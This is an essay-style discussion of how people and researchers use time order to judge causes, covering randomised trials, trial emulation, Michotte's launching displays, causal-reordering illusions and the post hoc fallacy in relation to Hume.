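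Random assignment also helps when researchers do not know when a disease began. If they assigned overweight people at random to a weight-loss programme or to no programme, some people would already have undetected dementia, but there would be about as many of them in each group. Early dementia could then not explain a difference between the groups, even though nobody knew who had it. Shimonovich and colleagues write that GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, initially rates randomised trials above other studies both because the exposure comes first and because randomisation makes the groups comparable.

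Researchers disagree about how much an emulated trial loses by lacking random assignment. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* describes how patients come to be treated as the only unavoidable difference between a target trial and its emulation. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, thinks this and other differences are serious enough to drop the word "emulation". Doctors consider frailty, memory and patients' wishes when they prescribe, but databases rarely record these. Records of even basic facts can be unreliable. At one New York hospital, 36.4% of smoking records gave the patient's status as unknown, and over half of patients had implausible changes in status, such as from current smoker to never having smoked.

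Vart also objects that patients in an emulation know which treatment they are taking, which may affect how they feel and how often doctors test them. This is a fair warning about comparing emulations with blinded trials, in which patients do not know their treatment. It is a weaker objection to emulation itself, because emulations usually target unblinded trials.

To show how often the results differ, Vart cites a comparison of emulations with trials chosen because they seemed possible to copy. The results differed in statistical significance in 28% of cases, and in 50% for the half of the trials that researchers could not copy closely. Vart goes too far in concluding that such an emulation is no better than flipping a coin. The correlation between the two sets of results was still 0.53, whereas coin flips would give a correlation of about zero. Two studies can also estimate similar effects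 when only one result is statistically significant, simply because one study is larger.

Mistakes made after randomisation can still bias a trial. If researchers assign a drug by coin toss but then count only the patients who took it for a full year, everyone left in the treated group must have survived that year, which reintroduces immortal time bias.

A trial can also establish that a treatment works without showing why. Rothman and Greenland imagine draining some swamps and not others to test the old theory that swamp gas causes malaria. Malaria falls where the swamps are drained, as the theory predicts. If the swamps were chosen at random, the trial would show that draining them prevents malaria, but the gas would still be the wrong explanation, because draining a swamp also gets rid of its mosquitoes.

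## How people use time order to judge causes

When deciding what caused a noise or a headache, most people rely on a few events they noticed themselves, because they have no trial or database to consult. Hume's second definition of a cause, which is based on habits formed by repeated experience, describes judgements like these. Psychologists have tested whether people need the repetition, how heavily they rely on time order, and whether they notice the order before they judge the cause.

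### Michotte's launching displays

In 1946 the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte published experiments that used coloured squares in place of Hume's billiard balls. A black square moves towards a stationary red one and stops when they touch, and the red square immediately moves off at the same speed. Observers said the black square bumped into the red one and made it go, and they did not need to see many such collisions first. If the black square kept moving after contact, they saw it push or carry the red one along.

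Michotte often tested only himself and two experienced colleagues. *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality* (White, 2025) reports 14 experiments based on his, with 100 students who probably knew nothing about the research. Each student took part in half of them and rated descriptions such as "launching". As Michotte had claimed, the impression weakened when the black square stopped further from the red one. Contiguity, which Hume dropped from his later definition, therefore affects what looks like a cause. White also tested delays of up to 0.2 seconds between the contact and the red square's motion, but these results only partly agreed with Michotte's.

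Hume said that he could find nothing in a collision beyond contact, time order and repetition, but Michotte's observers reported an impression of causation after a single display. Hume could reply that they had been watching things collide since infancy. White cites studies in which infants of about six months already responded differently to launching displays than to similar non-causal ones. Six months leaves less time for a habit to form, though infants of that age have seen many collisions. Other evidence suggests that the impression arises in the visual system rather than from later reflection. Hume could accept this too, because he thought habit works as quickly as a familiar word brings its meaning to mind.

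The displays don't undermine Hume's claim that nobody observes a power in the cause, because they are only moving patches of colour and nothing in them pushes anything. The impression also misrepresents real collisions. By Newton's third law, colliding objects push on each other equally hard, so we could just as well say that the red square makes the black one stop. Yet observers see causation only from the black square to the red one. The order of the stop and the start can't explain this, because they happen at the same moment. Perhaps observers go by which square was moving first.

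### Time order against correlation

People often have to judge causes that are new to them. In a 2006 study, David Lagnado and Steven Sloman repeatedly showed people a virus spreading among four computers and asked which computers had infected which. The instructions explained that the virus could stay hidden for varying lengths of time, so participants had reason to distrust the order in which infections appeared and to rely instead on which computers tended to be infected together.

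The order in which events appear can conflict with the correlations between them. Suppose that computer A has a virus in 100 rounds and passes it to B in 80 of them, and that B never has it otherwise. Because B is infected only when A is, while A is infected without B in the other 20 rounds, the pattern suggests that A infects B, even if the virus usually appears on B first. Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2018) report in *Time in Causal Structure Learning* that participants in Lagnado and Sloman's study preferred networks that matched the order of appearance, even when the correlations supported the opposite causal direction.

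People also treat information as a time sequence when it isn't one. Bramley and colleagues describe seven experiments by Benjamin Rottman and Frank Keil, in which people had to work out, for example, whether one of an amoeba's hormones causes it to produce another. If the second hormone appears after someone stimulates the first, it makes sense to compare the amoeba with its earlier state. But participants also compared successive measurements when the story strongly suggested that each came from a different amoeba. In a 2006 study by White, people read statements about the populations of five species and judged which species ate which. Their mistakes suggested that they took the order of the statements for the order of events, even after White had told them not to.

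Time order is a more reliable guide to causes when people act on a system than when they only watch it. In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, Lagnado and Sloman (2004) had some people watch a causal chain and others intervene in it. Those who intervened identified the correct causal structure more often. Their explanation was that someone who acts knows the action came before its results, whereas an observer may learn about events in a different order from the one in which they happened.

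### Learning from the intervals between events

Bramley and colleagues removed correlation by showing people devices whose parts always all switched on. In their first experiment, 31 people watched three circles, A, B and E, change colour within about a second, then divided 100 points among seven possible causal graphs. When the circles changed one after another, the chain A → B → E usually got the most points. A model based only on order matched the average judgements better (correlation 0.90) than one that also assumed similar delays on every link (0.80). The delays still had some influence. For example, when B changed just before E, people gave more points to a fork in which A causes both.

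Order alone cannot distinguish a chain from a fork, as with Suzy's throw, the hit and the breaking of the bottle, but the delays between events can if they vary. Suppose that S always comes first, then A, then B, and that the delay between S and A varies. In a chain, where S causes A and A causes B, B follows A after exactly one second. In a fork, where S causes A and B separately, B follows S after exactly two seconds.

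| Time from S to A | Time from S to B in the chain | Time from S to B in the fork |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 1 second | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 2 seconds |

In the chain, a late A makes B late as well. In the fork, B's timing does not depend on A's.

Bramley and colleagues gave 104 students devices of both kinds, some with less regular delays. After six trials, the students gave the chain about 10 more points when it was correct than when it was not. The difference grew to 22 points after twelve trials and to 34 after they saw a drawing of all the timings. They did no better than chance on a fork like the one in the table until they saw the drawing, perhaps because they were watching the gap between A and B rather than the time since S. In a fourth experiment, 60 people gave almost the same average judgements.

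Hume's definitions don't account for this kind of evidence, because the chain and the fork have the same constant conjunctions in the same order. In the chain, but not in the fork, B happens later when A does. Hume's seventh rule, about effects that grow or shrink with their causes, comes closer to covering this difference.

People seem to share Hume's view that causes come before their effects. Bramley, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2014), in *The order of things*, compared two models of how people infer causes from patterns of events. People's judgements agreed with the model that ruled out simultaneous causes. Tecwyn, Mazumder and Buchsbaum (2023), in *One- and two-year-olds’ causal interventions*, studied what toddlers do to produce an effect and concluded that they understand in their second year that causes must come first. These findings concern how people think, so they don't answer the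 argument that a force and the acceleration it causes are simultaneous.

### When beliefs change the order people report

The experiments so far rest on the assumption that people first observe the order of events and then use it to judge causes. Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013), in *Does the “Why” Tell Us the “When”?*, found that people's beliefs about causes can also affect the order they report seeing. They had 31 people play a computer game in which a red rectangle seemed to turn into a star because a green square hit a platform. The players then watched a clip in which the rectangle changed 0.2 seconds before the square hit the platform. Of these players, 32% reported the order correctly, compared with 63% of 35 people who had not played the game.

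The rectangle had also changed slightly too early throughout the game, so the players had never seen the supposed cause come first. This is awkward for Hume, who thought people get causal beliefs from the successions they experience. But more than a third of the people without training also got the order wrong, so the clip was hard to follow. The players may have used their belief to fill in what they had missed.

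In *Time Reordered* (2016), Bechlivanidis and Lagnado used a simpler display that needed no training. Three squares, A, B and C, stand in a row. A moves slowly up to B and stops. C immediately starts to move, and B starts 0.35 seconds later. Of the 29 people who saw this, 83% reported that B had moved before C, as it would in a normal series of collisions. Another 30 people saw the same clip without A, and 83% of them correctly reported that C had moved first. B and C moved the same way in both clips, so the first group's mistake can't be explained by the delay being too short to notice.

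The two groups also disagreed about causes. Those who saw A mostly thought that B made C move. Those who did not see A had weaker opinions but were more inclined to say that C made B move. They seem to have used time order to judge the cause, whereas the apparent collision seems to have determined how people who saw A judged both the cause and the order.

Bechlivanidis and Lagnado tested whether people who saw all three squares were so distracted that they missed B's motion and guessed. They showed 58 new people one clip and then asked them to pick it out from a pair, in which the other clip showed a normal collision. Only 38% of those who had seen B move late chose correctly, compared with 72% of those who had seen a clip in which B did not move at all. Most people therefore noticed whether B moved, even if they got its timing wrong.

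This still leaves open whether they saw the wrong order or only misremembered it a few seconds later. *Human Vision Reconstructs Time to Satisfy Causal Constraints* (Bechlivanidis, Buehner and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies in which a total of 607 people indicated when B and C moved. They placed B too early and C too late even though they paid full attention and watched the display repeatedly, which makes a memory error much less likely.

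Other studies have found related effects. Umemura (2017), in *Causal Context Presented in Subsequent Event Modifies the Perceived Timing of Cause and Effect*, showed people a ball falling to the floor and nearby objects that moved or changed colour. When the ball's impact seemed to cause these changes, people's reports of the timing shifted to put the impact first. The ball always fell the same way, so they could not have predicted what the objects would do. *Causality shifts the perceived temporal order of audio-visual events* reports that when two objects seemed to bounce and so to cause a sound, people's judgements of whether the objects met before or after the sound were biased. Tecwyn, Bechlivanidis and colleagues (2020), in *Causality influences children’s and adults’ experience of temporal order*, extended the work on reordering to 813 children.

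Bechlivanidis told PsyPost, in *Psychologists uncover a novel perceptual illusion*, that people work out the order of events from the causes they perceive or expect. If causal beliefs can determine the order people see, people cannot always be inferring the cause from the order. This also weakens Hume's appeal to experience against simultaneous causes. If people tend to see causes as coming first, that experience comes partly from the belief it is supposed to support.

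The problem is limited, however. The reordering experiments involve delays of a fraction of a second, and nobody has shown that people misperceive the order of events a day apart. Clocks and cameras can also establish the order independently of what people perceive. Bechlivanidis and Lagnado knew their participants were wrong only because a computer had controlled when each square moved.

### "After this, therefore because of this"

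Concluding that one event caused another merely because it came first is a fallacy known as *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"). Countless unrelated events come before any given effect, so time order alone can't prove causation. It can still be a sensible way to find a possible cause. Lagnado, Waldmann and colleagues (2007) argue in *Beyond covariation* that people use cues such as time order to form a hypothesis about what causes what, and then use statistical data to confirm or reject it.

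The inference works well when someone presses an unfamiliar switch and a light comes on at once. Lights seldom come on by themselves, little else happened in the moment between, and the person chose when to press. It works badly for a cold remedy, because colds go away anyway. Suppose that 100 people have colds and that the remedy does nothing:

| | Recover within a week | Do not recover |
|---|---|---|
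| Take the remedy | 72 | 8 |
| Do not take it | 18 | 2 |

People typically overestimate the link between a possible cause and an outcome when the outcome is common, as Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*. They studied this with a medical treatment that patients either received or did not, followed by recovery or no recovery. If 90 per cent of patients recover with or without a remedy, the remedy makes no difference. But if 80 people take it, 72 will then get better, and each of them could tell a convincing story that it worked.

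Hume required more than a single case of one event following another, so he did not commit the post hoc fallacy in its simplest form. But if everyone recovered from colds, his definition would have trouble excluding a cold remedy as a cause of recovery, just as it has trouble excluding eating carrots as a cause of eventual death. We would need to know what happens to people who don't take the remedy.

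The inference also fails when people expect the wrong delay. Someone who looks only at the past few weeks for the cause of a disease will miss one that began decades ago. It generally makes sense to suspect recent events first, because a longer interval gives other causes more time to act. But Bramley and colleagues point out that rats learn to avoid a food even when sickness starts hours after they eat it, which fits the actual delay in food poisoning. People are also less inclined to see a causal link when an effect comes sooner or later than their knowledge leads them to expect. They have more difficulty when they don't know how long the cause takes to act.

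People's memories of the timing may also depend on what they already believe. The neurologist Steven Novella told Nautilus, for *Making good use of bad timing*, that his patients' accounts of when things happened often differ from their medical records. A patient who blames an accident for a headache, for instance, may remember the two as closer together than they were. A doctor who then takes the remembered interval as evidence that the accident caused the headache is relying partly on what the patient already believed.
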